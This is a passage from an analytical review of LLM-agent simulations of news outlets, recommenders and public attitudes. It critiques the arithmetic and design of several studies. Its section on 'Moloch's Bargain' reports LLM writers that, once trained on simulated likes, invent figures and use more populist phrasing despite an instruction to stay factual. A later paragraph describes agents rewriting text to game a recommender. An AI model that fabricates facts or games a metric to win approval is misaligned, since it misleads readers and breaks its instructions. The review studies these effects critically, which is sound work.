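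In the 2024 version, ordinary user agents introduce the news. An agent receives an article's title and summary and posts a short comment on it, and other agents can then share the article with their own comments. The researcher can choose which outlets each agent reads. In one setup, agents promote outlets they agree with, and in another, they pick articles from the other side to criticise. The same article could therefore appear in the feed with praise in one run and criticism in another, so the choice of setup may matter as much as the article.

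The developers have since added accounts called News Pages, which the YSocial website describes as automated social media managers. Each one posts new articles from one site's feed. According to the *Modeling Choices* page of YSocial's documentation, these accounts also bring new topics onto the platform. When a user agent engages with a post, it adds the post's topic to its own interests, and topics fade if the agent stops engaging with them. News can therefore change what agents talk about without changing their opinions. MAWM cannot show this kind of influence, because every agent writes about the same survey question for the whole run.

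Y Social also has more features of a real platform. Each time an agent is active, the program prompts the language model to pick an action at random from a list. If the action is to read, the recommender shortlists posts and the program picks one. The agent says whether it likes the post, then decides whether to follow or unfollow the author. Researchers can choose among several recommenders, some of which rank posts by popularity or favour those from an agent's followers. With these, likes and follows change later feeds, which never happens in MAWM.

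The system that suggests whom to follow has a setting for how strongly it favours people with the same political leaning. If a run with a high setting ends in political clusters, the setting is the obvious explanation. Tracking attitudes is optional. YSocial's command-line guide, *The hard way*, lists a voting module in which agents state how they intend to vote after interacting with other agents' posts.

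Real outlets respond to real events and differ in many ways that a two-line profile leaves out. But a researcher cannot rerun a week of an outlet's coverage with the opposite editorial stance, so it is hard to separate the effect of the stance from that of the stories. The simulated users cannot influence the outlets either, since the journalists are not writing for them. Sandbox Social's *Scenario guide*, the documentation for another simulator, describes a simpler option in which news accounts post from a preset schedule. Every run can then include the same articles, but the outlets cannot respond to anything.

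Importing real news does not by itself make the simulated users realistic. *TeleTwin* (2026), a paper on simulating Telegram, points out that the Y Social case study shows plausible conversations and, as on real platforms, uneven activity among users, but does not compare either with real platform data.

### Attitudes that follow a formula

In MAWM, the language model determines how much a user's attitude changes. *LLM-Agent-based Social Simulation for Attitude Diffusion* (Reji, 2026) uses a language model to write the posts but a fixed formula to update attitudes. The simulation follows 100 agents for 15 days after a large anti-immigration march in Dublin on 26 April 2025. Attitudes run from −1 (strongly pro-immigration) to +1 (strongly anti-immigration). The simulation has no recommender. Each agent has about six neighbours on average in a fixed network, and these neighbours influence its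 attitude.

Ten percent of the agents are media agents, which represent journalists and institutional commentators. Their attitudes start between −0.3 and +0.3 and change by the same formula as everyone else's. Public opinion can therefore influence the media agents' attitudes, which is impossible in MAWM.

On each simulated day, the program searches the web for news about the march and gives every agent the results, along with a summary of its recent posts and an entry from a prepared timeline of events. Because the search is live, it could return articles written after the day in question. The language model writes a post of up to 40 words for the agent, and a second call to the model scores the post from −1 to +1. Then comes the update:

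new attitude = inertia × old attitude + (1 − inertia) × (0.4 × post score + 0.3 × peer pull + 0.3 × beliefs)

Inertia lies between 0.5 and 1 and is higher for less open-minded agents. Peer pull is the gap between the neighbours' average post score and the agent's own attitude, multiplied by the agent's conformity and its trust in its peers. The beliefs term adds the agent's beliefs that immigration is an economic threat (weighted 0.3), a cultural threat (0.3) and a security threat (0.2), then subtracts its belief in humanitarian duty (0.2).

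Reji's agents have an inertia of at least 0.5, so they cannot reverse their position overnight, whereas MAWM agents can. For further stability, Reji prompts the language model to change an agent's stance gradually.

The formula also pulls attitudes toward the centre, for a reason that is easy to miss. When an agent agrees with its neighbours, the peer pull is zero, but the formula still gives that zero 30% of the weight in the bracket. Consider an agent at +0.8 with an inertia of 0.75 and a beliefs term of 0.5. Its post scores +0.8 and its neighbours' posts average +0.8, so everyone agrees. The new attitude is:

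0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.72

If the agent's posts keep matching its attitude and its neighbours moderate at the same pace, its attitude will be about 0.30 after 15 days. In a DeGroot model, the attitudes of a group in full agreement would not change.

Posts that are more extreme than the agent's attitude can offset some of this. But even if every post scored +1 and all four beliefs were as anti-immigration as possible, no attitude could stay above about +0.75 in the long run. The far-right agents, a fifth of the population, start anywhere between +0.5 and +1. Reji describes the design but does not report how attitudes changed in the Dublin run. If polarisation fell, the arithmetic alone could explain it.

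The news affects an agent's attitudes through two beliefs, which the program raises according to how many relevant words it counts in the day's timeline entry. Words such as "arson", "attack" and "deport" raise the agent's belief in a security threat, and words such as "refugee", "asylum" and "children" raise its humanitarian belief. The count ignores meaning, so a headline condemning an arson attack on an asylum centre would count as two threat words and one humanitarian word.

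The news also influences the post that the language model writes, which matters much more. For an agent with an inertia of 0.75 and the strongest emotional reactions, three threat words add 0.18 to the security belief. The belief stays raised afterwards, but it shifts the agent's attitude by less than 0.003 that day. If the same news leads the language model to write a post that scores 0.3 higher, the attitude shifts by 0.03. So even with a fixed formula for attitudes, most of the immediate effect of the news depends on how the language model predicts such a person would react.

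## What changed when news agents entered the simulated feed

Before adding any news, Zhang and colleagues compared their simulated populations with real survey answers. About 100 user agents from India, Japan and the United States answered the trade question, as did about 100 from South Korea, Brazil and Peru. Another 100, from Zimbabwe, answered the marriage question. For this check, agents read only posts from their own country.

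### How closely the agents matched real surveys

The measure of fit is the root mean square error. This is the square root of the average squared gap between the simulated and real share for each answer, with the average taken over all answers, rounds and countries. If the survey shares for three answers were 50%, 30% and 20% and the agents' shares were 60%, 30% and 10%, the error would be about 0.08.

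Zhang and colleagues tried five language models and kept Llama-4-Maverick, which had the lowest error in every country except Japan. Its errors were 0.158 for India, Japan and the United States, 0.142 for South Korea, Brazil and Peru, and 0.081 for Zimbabwe. These figures slightly overstate the model's accuracy, because the researchers chose it for its fit to the same surveys. Which model fits better also depends on the question. In a separate test with 50 Peruvian agents, Llama-4-Maverick had the lower error on trade (0.181, against 0.472 for GPT-4o-mini), but GPT-4o-mini had the lower error on whether the gap between rich and poor is a problem (0.131, against 0.190).

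An error of 0.15 is hard to judge without a baseline. One possible baseline is a simulation that splits every country's vote evenly between the answers. Pew Research Center's *Topline Results* (2014) gives real answers to the trade question for all six countries, and the World Values Survey (2024) gives answers to the marriage question from 1,215 Zimbabweans interviewed in 2020. The last column below shows the even split's error against those figures, leaving out people who gave no opinion. The other columns show the agents' error at different temperatures of the softmax that records their votes.

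| Population | Agents, temperature 0.25 (the one used) | Agents, temperature 0.5 | Agents, temperature 2 | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, Japan, United States | 0.158 | 0.134 | 0.152 | 0.164 |
| South Korea, Brazil, Peru | 0.142 | 0.072 | 0.091 | 0.110 |
| Zimbabwe | 0.081 | 0.060 | 0.050 | 0.115 |

At the temperature Zhang and colleagues used, the agents were barely more accurate than an even split for the first group of countries and less accurate than one for the second. The agents do slightly better by comparison if the first group's real answers come from 2018, for which an even split would have had an error of 0.184. Stokes (2018) reports those answers in *Americans, Like Many in Other Advanced Economies, Not Convinced of Trade’s Benefits*, which does not cover Peru.

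The agents' raw votes seem to contain some information about real opinion. At a temperature of 0.5, the error for South Korea, Brazil and Peru halves to 0.072, well below that of an even split. The main problem was that the recording formula overstated the agents' certainty.

The Zimbabwean result is harder to interpret. A temperature of 2 flattens votes so much that an agent's complete certainty in one of four answers becomes 35% for that answer and 21.5% for each of the others. This nearly uniform output fits better than the original, reducing the error from 0.081 to 0.050. But agents who answered at random would produce much the same output, so the good match may show only that the survey answers in the benchmark were fairly evenly spread.

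In the World Values Survey's published answers, 8.7% of respondents strongly agreed that a girl should honour her family's wishes, 24.2% agreed, 41.1% disagreed and 25.7% strongly disagreed. At a temperature of 2, no answer can receive less than 21.5%, so the gap on "Strongly agree" alone would produce an error of at least 0.06. The reported error of 0.050 must come from a comparison with a different set of answers, which makes the Zimbabwean fit hard to assess.

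Zhang and colleagues consider temperature's effect on the fit modest, but temperature also affects the size of every attitude change they report.

They also tested whether agents match surveys better when they write in their own language. Agents writing in the native language matched the surveys better than those writing in English in 13 of 21 non-English-speaking countries. This is weak evidence, because chance alone would give 13 or more about one time in five. For 17 of those countries, they used GPT-4o-mini, the model that did so badly on trade in Peru.

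Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they compared their agents with a single survey snapshot, not with changes in people's views over months or years. Data on such changes are scarce, and a model's training data may already contain the outcomes of past events. A good fit would therefore be only indirect evidence that agents respond to news as people do.

### One outlet pushing one answer

Next, Zhang and colleagues gave each country one news agent that wrote in the local language. In the positive condition, the outlet argued that trade raises wages or, in Zimbabwe, that a girl should honour her family's wishes. In the negative condition, it argued the opposite. The researchers averaged the vote share for the outlet's answer over the last three rounds, then subtracted that answer's share in the runs without news. For Zimbabwe, they combined the two "agree" answers and the two "disagree"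 answers.

A country where most agents already accept the outlet's answer has little room to move. Zhang and colleagues correct for this "headroom":

corrected effect = change in share / (1 − starting share)

In India, "Increase" already had a 0.75 share of the vote before any news, and positive news raised it by only 0.032. Dividing by the remaining 0.25 gives 0.13, so the outlet won about 13% of the vote that "Increase" did not already have. Without this correction, news would seem to have almost no effect on Indian agents.

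The correction is sensible, but dividing by 0.25 also multiplies any chance difference between runs by four. India's average attitude score runs from 0 for "Increase" to 2 for "Decrease", so moving 0.032 of the vote to "Increase" lowers it by 0.032 to 0.064. In the later trade runs with foreign contact, the standard deviation of that score across three runs was 0.134. If the news runs varied as much, the Indian effect could easily be noise.

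The recording formula also complicates the headroom correction. Suppose agents in one country raise their raw share for "Increase" from 0.5 to 0.6 and agents in another raise theirs from 0.7 to 0.8, with the remainder split evenly between the other two answers. The recorded shares rise by 0.14 and 0.07, respectively. The correction turns these effects into 0.32 and 0.40, so the same change in raw votes now looks larger in the country that started higher.

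The largest response to negative news was in Zimbabwe. The outlet arguing for the girl's choice had a corrected effect of 0.51, so it won over about half of the opposing vote. The outlet arguing for the family's wishes had almost no effect. One possible reason is that the agents already sympathized with the girl, judging by the posts Zhang and colleagues print, so an outlet on her side was developing a point the agents had made themselves.

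The pro-family outlet may also have been less persuasive because it repeated itself. GPT-5 gave its articles an average of only 2.4 out of 5 for uniqueness. But that average covers only five articles, and Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5 grade output only from the positive condition, so there are no grades to show whether the more persuasive outlet was less repetitive. They also caution that GPT-5 may have unmeasured biases as a judge.

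In the same grading, the Zimbabwean agents' votes were somewhat less consistent with the reasoning that preceded them than votes in the two trade runs were. GPT-5 scored this consistency at 3.9 on average for the Zimbabwean agents, compared with 4.5 and 4.7 for the trade runs.

Peru's agents hardly responded to either outlet, with corrected effects of about 0.05 in both directions. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as genuine stability in the simulated population, but the stability may be specific to these outlets. When Peruvian agents could read posts from Brazilian agents, the two countries' attitudes converged within five rounds.

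### What happened when countries could read each other

That convergence comes from a separate set of trade runs with no news agents. Users from the countries in each group shared one platform, and the recommender determined whose posts reached users in other countries. Any change in these runs therefore comes from ordinary users' posts or the agents' own drift, so the runs provide no evidence about publishers.

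Zhang and colleagues measure how inward-looking a country's feeds are with the inbreeding-homophily index:

index = (d − q) / (1 − q)

Here d is the share of posts in a country's feeds that come from that country, and q is the country's share of posts across all feeds. The index is 1 if readers see only posts from their own country, 0 if their feeds contain the same share of those posts as all feeds combined, and negative if they contain a smaller share.

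The index can climb quickly, as it did for South Korea. In round 1, 73.3% of the posts recommended to South Korean agents came from Brazil and Peru, and 26.7% came from South Korea. If South Korean posts made up 28% of all feeds, roughly in line with South Korea's share of users, the index would be about −0.02. The foreign share fell to 3.5% by round 8, which would put the index at about 0.95, and was zero after round 12.

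A random feed would have produced a figure close to 73.3%, so that number need not indicate heavy foreign influence. Of the 98 other users whose posts a South Korean agent could receive, 71 (72%) were Brazilian or Peruvian. Zhang and colleagues describe the South Korean users as more willing to read foreign posts, which is a bit misleading, because agents in MAWM read whatever the recommender gives them. The recommender hadn't yet separated the South Koreans from everyone else.

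Over the run, South Korea's attitude score fell from about 0.8 to about 0.3, a large move toward the view that trade raises wages. The shift was consistent across three runs, with a standard deviation of only 0.024. Zhang and colleagues think the early wave of pro-trade posts from Brazil and Peru caused it. The timing fits that explanation, and South Korea seems to have had little influence on those countries, since few of its posts reached them.

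The South Koreans ended up more favourable to trade than the Brazilians and Peruvians who had supposedly persuaded them. Averaging the three countries' views would have left them somewhere in between. Perhaps the South Koreans kept persuading one another after the foreign posts disappeared. Zhang and colleagues say that opinions in their case studies may converge faster than in reality, because LLM agents tend to agree too readily.

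To follow the process more closely, the researchers looked for "brokers", users who receive a foreign post and whose own post then reaches at least two compatriots in the same round. South Korean brokers and their readers moved toward "Increase" after seeing posts from Peru or Brazil, whereas American brokers and their readers mostly stuck with "Decrease" after seeing posts from Japan or India. However, the researchers selected chains in which both the broker and the readers had changed their votes, so the chains illustrate how a foreign argument could spread but can't show how often it happened.

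The recommender kept Japanese agents, unlike South Korean ones, largely apart from the start, and foreign posts soon almost disappeared from their feeds. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless report that Japanese scores converged sharply toward India's after contact, settling at 0.5 to 0.6. Any direct influence from foreign posts must have come mainly in the early rounds.

The real answers in Pew Research Center's and Stokes's figures, converted to the same scale, give some idea of how realistic these movements are. Lower scores are more favourable to trade.

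| Country | Simulated score | Real score, 2014 | Real score, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 0.5–0.6 after contact | 1.29 | 1.21 |
| United States | 1.0–1.2 throughout | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| South Korea | About 0.8, falling to 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.60 |

The Japanese agents are far more enthusiastic about trade than real Japanese people, only 10% of whom said in 2014 that it raises wages. Zhang and colleagues attribute the agents' view to Japan's strategic interest in open trade. That may be the government's position, but most Japanese people evidently did not share it. The American agents started close to real American opinion but barely moved, while real opinion shifted by 0.30 in four years.

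South Korea's agents also started close to the real 2014 figure, then moved well past the 2018 one. In 2014, real opinion in Brazil and Peru was about the same as in South Korea, with scores of 0.71 and 0.76, so the real countries had little disagreement to resolve. Nobody has established how much real time a simulated round represents, so the simulation can only be roughly compared with the real four-year changes.

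In a related test, Zhang and colleagues checked whether mixing two cultures would approximate a third. They let 50 Argentine and 50 Bolivian agents talk to each other about trade, then compared the mixed group's average post with that of 50 Peruvian agents. The distance was 0.050, compared with 0.080 for Argentine agents alone and 0.071 for Bolivian agents alone. They interpret Peru as a blend of the European heritage that Argentina represents and the Indigenous heritage that Bolivia represents. But averaging two groups' posts tends to bring the result closer to a third group's whatever the cultures, because the midpoint between two points is often nearer to a third point than either of them is. To be convincing, the test would need to show that other pairs of countries don't work equally well.

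### Five Dutch outlets and 50 Dutch users

Zhang and colleagues use the marriage question to compare publishers with ordinary users. Zimbabwean agents start between "Agree" and "Disagree", averaging 1.5 to 1.7 on a scale from 0 (strongly agree that the girl should honour her family's wishes) to 3 (strongly disagree). One condition adds 50 Dutch user agents who strongly disagree, and the other adds five Dutch news agents that promote the same answer. The researchers chose the two countries for their ranks on the United Nations' Gender Inequality Index, 8th for the Netherlands and 153rd for Zimbabwe.

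The five outlets moved Zimbabwean attitudes noticeably more than the 50 users did. Zhang and colleagues originally concluded that news organisations are the stronger force for changing norms and that the media can break through filter bubbles. But the two conditions differ in several ways besides the type of source.

| | Dutch outlets | Dutch users |
|---|---|---|
| Place in Zimbabwean feeds | At least one of five posts every round | No guaranteed place |
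| Share of recommended posts | At least 20% | Under 2% |
| Posts seen by an average Zimbabwean agent over 20 rounds | At least 20 | Fewer than 2 |
| Instructions | Try to influence public attitudes | Share knowledge and an opinion |
| Label in the feed | "News Media" | None |

Reach is the most obvious explanation. A third of all users were Dutch, so a random feed would have contained about 33% Dutch posts. The recommender cut that to under 2%, and the homophily index for Zimbabwe stayed close to 1. The news outlets got through the filter bubble only because they were guaranteed a place in the feed, not because of anything they wrote.

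An average Zimbabwean agent saw at least ten times as many posts from the outlets as from the Dutch users. If the outlets' total effect was less than ten times as large, a single Dutch user's post may have been more persuasive than a single news article, and the experiment doesn't rule this out. Repetition might have weakened the later articles, or it might have helped agents retain the message, since an agent's active memory holds only three takeaways and a new article arrives every round.

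To separate reach from persuasiveness, the researchers could reserve one place per round in every Zimbabwean feed and keep all other Dutch posts out. The reserved post would come from a Dutch outlet in one set of runs and from a Dutch user in another. A third set would use an ordinary Zimbabwean post to show how attitudes drift without Dutch influence. Five Dutch users could write all the Dutch user posts, to match the number of Dutch outlets.

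If attitudes moved equally in the first two sets, reach would explain the original result. If the outlets still moved attitudes more, the researchers could swap the labels, presenting articles as users' posts and users' posts as news. A larger effect for anything labelled "News Media" would suggest that the source's authority was responsible. If the articles had more effect under either label, the cause would more likely be the writing. The researchers could also stop guaranteeing the outlets a place in the feed and see whether the outlets' articles disappear from Zimbabwean feeds, as the Dutch users' posts did.

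Three runs per condition might not be enough to detect a difference between conditions. The standard deviation of the final attitude score between runs was 0.059 with Dutch users and 0.052 with Dutch outlets. With that much variation, the averages of two sets of three runs would have to differ by roughly 0.13 for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Ten runs per set would lower that threshold to about 0.05.

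In the current version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to the structure of exposure, in which news reaches agents broadly while posts from individuals are scattered. The experiment supports this claim better than one about persuasion, although they built the broad reach into the simulation. The simulation did show that agents changed their answers when at least a fifth of their feed argued for one side. The researchers describe MAWM as a complement to other methods and do not offer it as a predictive model of how societies change.

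They also cite outside evidence that attitudes in Zimbabwe are changing. Surveys on a related issue suggest that the change has been uneven. The World Values Survey (2021) found that 52% of Zimbabweans with an opinion agreed in 2001 that men make better political leaders than women. The share rose to 57% in 2012 and fell to 45% in 2020. These figures don't show whether foreign news played any part.

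On the marriage question, 67% of Zimbabweans with an opinion disagreed in 2020, which gives a score of 1.84. The simulated Zimbabweans started out more traditional than that, so at least some of the apparent spread of a Dutch norm would only have brought the agents closer to views that real Zimbabweans already held.

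## Publishers that adapt to what their audience rewards

The news agents in MAWM keep a fixed stance and never learn how their articles perform. *News Consumption in the Digital Age* (Capozza, Haaland and colleagues, 2026) points out that real online outlets see the clicks and shares for each article and can change the framing in real time. Print newspapers knew how many copies they sold but not which articles sold them.

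A simulated publisher can adapt in four steps:

1. It writes two or more versions of a story.
2. An audience reads them and picks a favourite.
3. The researchers train the writer on the winner, so that its later stories resemble it.
4. The writer moves on to the next story, and the cycle repeats.

This process can produce exaggeration without anyone asking for it, because the effect of a slight audience preference compounds over many rounds. Suppose a tenth of a writer's drafts exaggerate, and the audience prefers an exaggerated draft to a plain one 60% of the time. With two drafts per story, 11.8% of the winning drafts exaggerate. If each round's drafts exaggerate as often as the previous round's winners, the share reaches 43% after ten rounds.

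### Training a writer on likes

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou took two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, through the first three steps. Each model wrote two social media posts for each of 1,024 CNN and Daily Mail articles, with instructions to get the most likes while staying faithful to the facts. Twenty simulated readers, all played by GPT-4o-mini, then wrote their thoughts on the two posts and chose one to like. Their personas were film characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

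El and Zou compared two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, they trained the model on the post that readers chose, along with the reasoning the model had written before it, and discarded the other post. In text feedback, they also trained the model to predict the readers' thoughts about both posts. Those thoughts can show which part of a post worked, not just which post won.

They tested the trained models on 1,024 other articles. Their best-known result is that Qwen, trained with text feedback, got 7.5% more engagement and produced 188.6% more disinformation. The 7.5% means that the trained model won 57.5% of the votes against the untrained version, 7.5 points more than an even split. The 188.6% means that the share of posts with disinformation nearly tripled, from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts to 49. About 95% of the trained model's posts still contained no disinformation.

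El and Zou count a post as "disinformation" only if GPT-4o finds a number or quantitative claim in it that was not in the article, so an invented quotation would pass. In their example, an article about a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, reports at least 78 deaths. The untrained model's post gave no death toll, while the post from the model trained with text feedback gave 80. A post without numbers cannot fail this test, so the disinformation rate could rise because training made posts include more numbers, even if the model was no more likely to get each number wrong.

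El and Zou checked GPT-4o's verdicts on 20 posts by hand and agreed with 18. Twenty posts is a small sample for checking something so rare, because an error rate of a few percent would be as large as the rates they were measuring.

They also repeated the experiment with readers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city.

| Writer | Training | Readers | Votes won | Posts with numbers not in the article |
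|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Winners only | Film characters | 55.4% | 1.66% before, 3.97% after |
| Qwen | Text feedback | Film characters | 57.5% | 1.66% before, 4.79% after |
| Llama | Winners only | Film characters | 52.8% | 7.78% before, 6.64% after |
| Llama | Text feedback | Film characters | 52.4% | 7.78% before, 5.53% after |
| Qwen | Winners only | Demographic profiles | 52.4% | 2.70% before, 2.38% after |
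| Qwen | Text feedback | Demographic profiles | 55.7% | 2.70% before, 4.79% after |
| Llama | Winners only | Demographic profiles | 55.1% | 5.86% before, 4.39% after |
| Llama | Text feedback | Demographic profiles | 55.8% | 5.86% before, 5.66% after |

The trained model won more votes in all eight cases, but its disinformation rate rose in only three, all with Qwen. Readers have no influence on a model before training, yet Llama's starting rate was 7.78% in one set of tests and 5.86% in the other. That gap is about 20 posts, almost as large as the biggest fall after training, so the falls may be noise. Qwen's rise with text feedback looks more reliable because it appeared with both kinds of reader.

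The results for populism are more consistent. In an election version of the experiment, the models wrote campaign statements from the biographies of congressional candidates, and simulated voters chose between them. Populist phrases such as "take back" became more common in all eight cases. For Qwen with text feedback and film-character voters, the share of statements containing them rose from 26.7% to 29.9%. El and Zou's abstract reports a 4.9% gain in vote share alongside 12.5% more populist rhetoric, but the first figure is from Llama and the second is from Qwen.

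### What simulated likes can establish

The simulated readers saw the two posts but not the article, so they could not tell when a number was invented and cannot have been rewarding falsehood itself. They may have preferred precise or dramatic posts, some of which contained invented numbers.

All 20 readers were also the same language model in different roles. El and Zou acknowledge that a writer may partly learn this model's preferred style from text feedback. They add that real users can draw on outside knowledge and may punish fabrication.

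Only a third version of the experiment, about selling products, tested one of the writers on people. Thirty-eight participants compared Llama's descriptions of 49 products from before and after training with text feedback. They preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. That is decent evidence that simulated shoppers can predict which sales pitch people like. It doesn't show that people prefer the news posts with invented numbers, because the participants didn't see those posts.

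The experiment shows that a model may disobey an instruction to stay faithful to the facts once training rewards approval. The audience's reactions influenced the writer only once, since El and Zou did not collect new reactions to the trained model's posts and train it again.

### Adding a second goal

A publisher that rewards only engagement has no incentive to keep its editorial stance fixed. *Balancing Engagement and Polarization* (Cheng, Ofek and Yoganarasimhan, 2025) tried rewarding both. Cheng and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to score 13,508 *New York Times* articles from 1 to 10 on how engaging and how politically divisive they were. They call the second score polarisation, but it describes the text, not the spread of its readers' attitudes.

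An article that was one point more engaging was about 1.1 points more divisive on average, and controlling for topic barely changed this. In human ratings of about 1,000 articles, the difference was 0.7 points. So engagement and divisiveness were already linked in journalists' writing. When GPT-4o-mini rewrote the articles to be more engaging, the average engagement score rose from 7.68 to 8.99 and divisiveness rose from 5.53 to 5.89.

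The researchers then trained Llama-3-8B to do the rewriting, using direct preference optimisation. In this method, the model sees two versions of an article, and training makes it more likely to write the preferred one. For one model, the preferred version was always the more engaging one. For another, the training target was in effect:

0.5 × reward for engagement + 0.5 × reward for low divisiveness − penalty for straying from the starting model

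The starting model also matters because of the penalty. The runs in the first two rows below started from a model that Cheng and colleagues had already trained to write engagingly, and the run in the third started from one they had trained to write less divisively. Another language model, Gemini-1.5-Flash, scored the rewritten articles against the originals.

| Training goal | Change in engagement | Change in divisiveness |
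|---|---|---|
| Engagement only | +2.57 | +1.75 |
| Both goals | +2.13 | +0.80 |
| Both goals, less divisive starting model | −0.05 | −0.78 |

Adding the second goal, low divisiveness, reduced the gain in engagement by about a sixth and the rise in divisiveness by more than half. The model did this largely by changing features such as provocative language and balance, which had a large effect on divisiveness and a smaller one on engagement. Changing the weights was less selective, since raising the weight on low divisiveness from 0.1 to 0.9 lowered divisiveness by about 0.6 points and engagement by about 1.1.

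This study models less of the feedback loop than El and Zou's. It measures engagement by a language model's assessment of an article, so it has no readers choosing what to like. It also has no recommender, and feedback reaches the writer only during training. The result is best read as evidence about the writer, namely that a publisher can fairly easily limit the side effects of chasing engagement, provided it measures them.

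### Writing for the recommender

On a platform, readers can reward an article only if the recommender shows it to them. In *LLM-Generated Fake News Induces Truth Decay in News Ecosystem*, Hu, Sheng and colleagues (2025) tested how recommenders rank news written by language models. They used stories that the fact-checking site GossipCop had rated real or fake, and records of which stories 5,000 Twitter users had tweeted or commented on. They trained two recommenders to predict each user's next story from a list of half real and half fake stories.

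When people had written all the stories, real news took 56.6% of the top five places with one of the recommenders. After Hu and colleagues added a machine-written version of every story to the lists, that share fell to between 49.8% and 55.2%, depending on which language model wrote the new versions and how much freedom it had. With both recommenders, fake news overtook real news only when Llama rewrote the fake stories to be more convincing, and then by less than half a percentage point.

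The comparison is not quite fair to real news. The researchers had the language models only paraphrase real stories, to avoid introducing errors, but also had them rewrite fake stories more persuasively or write new ones. Real news may therefore have lost ground partly because the models had more freedom when writing fake stories, and not because those stories were false. Having the models rewrite real stories persuasively too, with the facts checked, would separate the two effects.

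The effect grew when machine-written stories entered the data used to train the recommenders. As their share rose, fake stories that the language models had written from scratch eventually ranked above real ones. Hu and colleagues attribute this to perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Both recommenders process articles with an older language model, BERT, and machine-written text tends to be easier for it to predict. In their data, more predictable stories tended to rank higher.

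Hu and colleagues cover how the recommender ranks articles and how it is retrained. They set the share of machine-written stories in users' histories themselves, so the ranking doesn't affect what users read next, and no publisher reacts to it. In *ID-Free Not Risk-Free* (2024), LLM agents respond to the ranking by rewriting an item's description, checking whether the recommender now shows it more often, and revising the text again. The ranking therefore influences the writing without any readers being involved. A publisher that trained its writer to maximize reach might end up with smooth, predictable prose even if readers had shown no preference for it.

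Some simulations include creators, a recommender and users. *Autonomous Information Seeking* describes CreAgent, a 2025 simulation by Ye and colleagues for evaluating recommenders over long periods. In it, LLM agents play both the users and the content creators of a platform modelled on YouTube.

### Audiences that choose their source

So far, each writer has had one audience, but if people can choose between sources, each source may learn from a different public. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) study this with AI models as the sources in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*. They describe a spiral in which Democrats and Republicans choose different models, each model learns from its own users, and the growing differences attract audiences that are even more one-sided.

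The evidence for the first link comes from an earlier experiment with 1,884 Americans. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when the researchers paid them for accurate answers.

For the second link, Törnberg and colleagues trained pairs of identical models on simulated feedback, one from an audience that was 90% Democratic and the other from one that was 90% Republican, a deliberately extreme split. They then tested each pair on 160 new survey questions on which the parties disagree strongly. The paired models chose different answers on 12% of the questions for Mistral-7B, 21% for GPT-OSS-20B and 41% for Qwen2.5-1.5B. In all five runs for each of the three models, the differences leaned on average in the expected political direction.

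Some of this divergence could be random. The researchers did not train pairs of these models on the same audience, which would have shown how much, but a smaller experiment with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model gives a rough idea. Two copies trained on separate audiences answered 31.9% of questions differently, compared with 3.8% when both learned from the general population. Gentler training also reduced the divergence, to 3.1% for the larger Qwen model and 3.8% for Mistral.

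To see what happens when choice and learning feed each other, Törnberg and colleagues turned to a numerical simulation with 5,000 users and four AI models, all placed on a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right). Users are more likely to choose a model close to their own position, and a number α sets how much closeness matters. Each model then updates:

new position = old position + 0.05 × (average feedback − old position) − 0.01 × old position

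The last term pulls every model back toward neutral. A model at +0.05 whose users' feedback averages +0.32 moves to about +0.063. If its audience stayed the same, it would settle at about +0.27, slightly more moderate than its users.

With α at 4, small initial differences between the models grew into lasting ones. The lasting differences largely disappeared when the researchers shuffled the feedback between models or gave every model the same pooled feedback.

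The equations also give an approximate threshold for α. When the models are still close together, they move apart only if α times the users' average distance from neutral exceeds 1 + 0.01/0.05, or 1.2. That distance is about 0.41, so α has to be above roughly 2.9. The experiment with real people doesn't give a single value for α, because the estimate depends on how large a political difference they perceived between the models. Törnberg and colleagues' four main estimates are 1.0, 2.0, 2.1 and 4.0, and only the last is above the threshold. With these settings, the spiral is possible but requires fairly favourable assumptions. A habit of returning to the same model, which the main simulation leaves out, would make the spiral easier to start.

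In this simulation, users' choices shape the models and the models shape users' choices, but users' positions never change, so the sources can split without any change in public attitudes. The third link also has not been tested directly, since nobody has shown real users the two trained models to see whether they would sort themselves between them.

### How real newsrooms respond

*Metrics in action* (Mukerjee, Yang and Peng, 2023) analysed 2.23 million Facebook posts that 29 US news outlets published from 2015 to 2019. It grouped the posts by topic and estimated whether topics that drew more engagement got more coverage afterwards, controlling for their news value. Overall they did, but the size of the response varied greatly between outlets. A handful of right-wing outlets responded more than the others, and did so on partisan politics, not entertainment.

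A big story can attract both readers and further coverage without one causing the other. To isolate the effect of popularity on coverage, Cagé, Hervé and Mazoyer (2022), in *Social Media Influence Mainstream Media*, use differences in popularity that came from Twitter itself, such as those due to how well connected the users who tweeted about a story were. For equally newsworthy stories, more popularity on Twitter led to more coverage in mainstream media, especially at outlets that rely heavily on advertising.

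Changes to a platform's ranking may have similar effects. In 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, warned about a Facebook update that was boosting junk and divisive content. *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (2022) recounts this and adds that the update led to more negative political messaging in Poland.

Journalists also resist metrics. Mukerjee and colleagues cite an experiment in which journalists gave items with better audience figures a more prominent place on a website, but only if the items were soft news. Professional norms seem to have restrained them on hard news, whereas El and Zou's LLM writers were restrained only by a line in a prompt.

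This is good evidence that newsrooms respond to their audience, but it mostly concerns their choice of topics. El and Zou's writers had to write each post about an assigned article, so they could adapt only their wording and facts, which Mukerjee and colleagues did not measure. Publishers can also adapt in ways that a text simulation leaves out. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) finds that newspapers have not used cheap machine-written text to publish more articles. They published moderately fewer new articles and mainly added images and other media.

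Publishers may also adapt their political slant. Capozza and colleagues cite an analysis of hard news from the 100 most-visited US outlets in 2019, in which only about 33% of the variation in slant was between outlets and the other 67% was between articles from the same outlet. A news agent that takes the same stance in every article lacks this variation within an outlet, so it cannot learn which slants its readers reward.

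## Simulated experiments that change the feed

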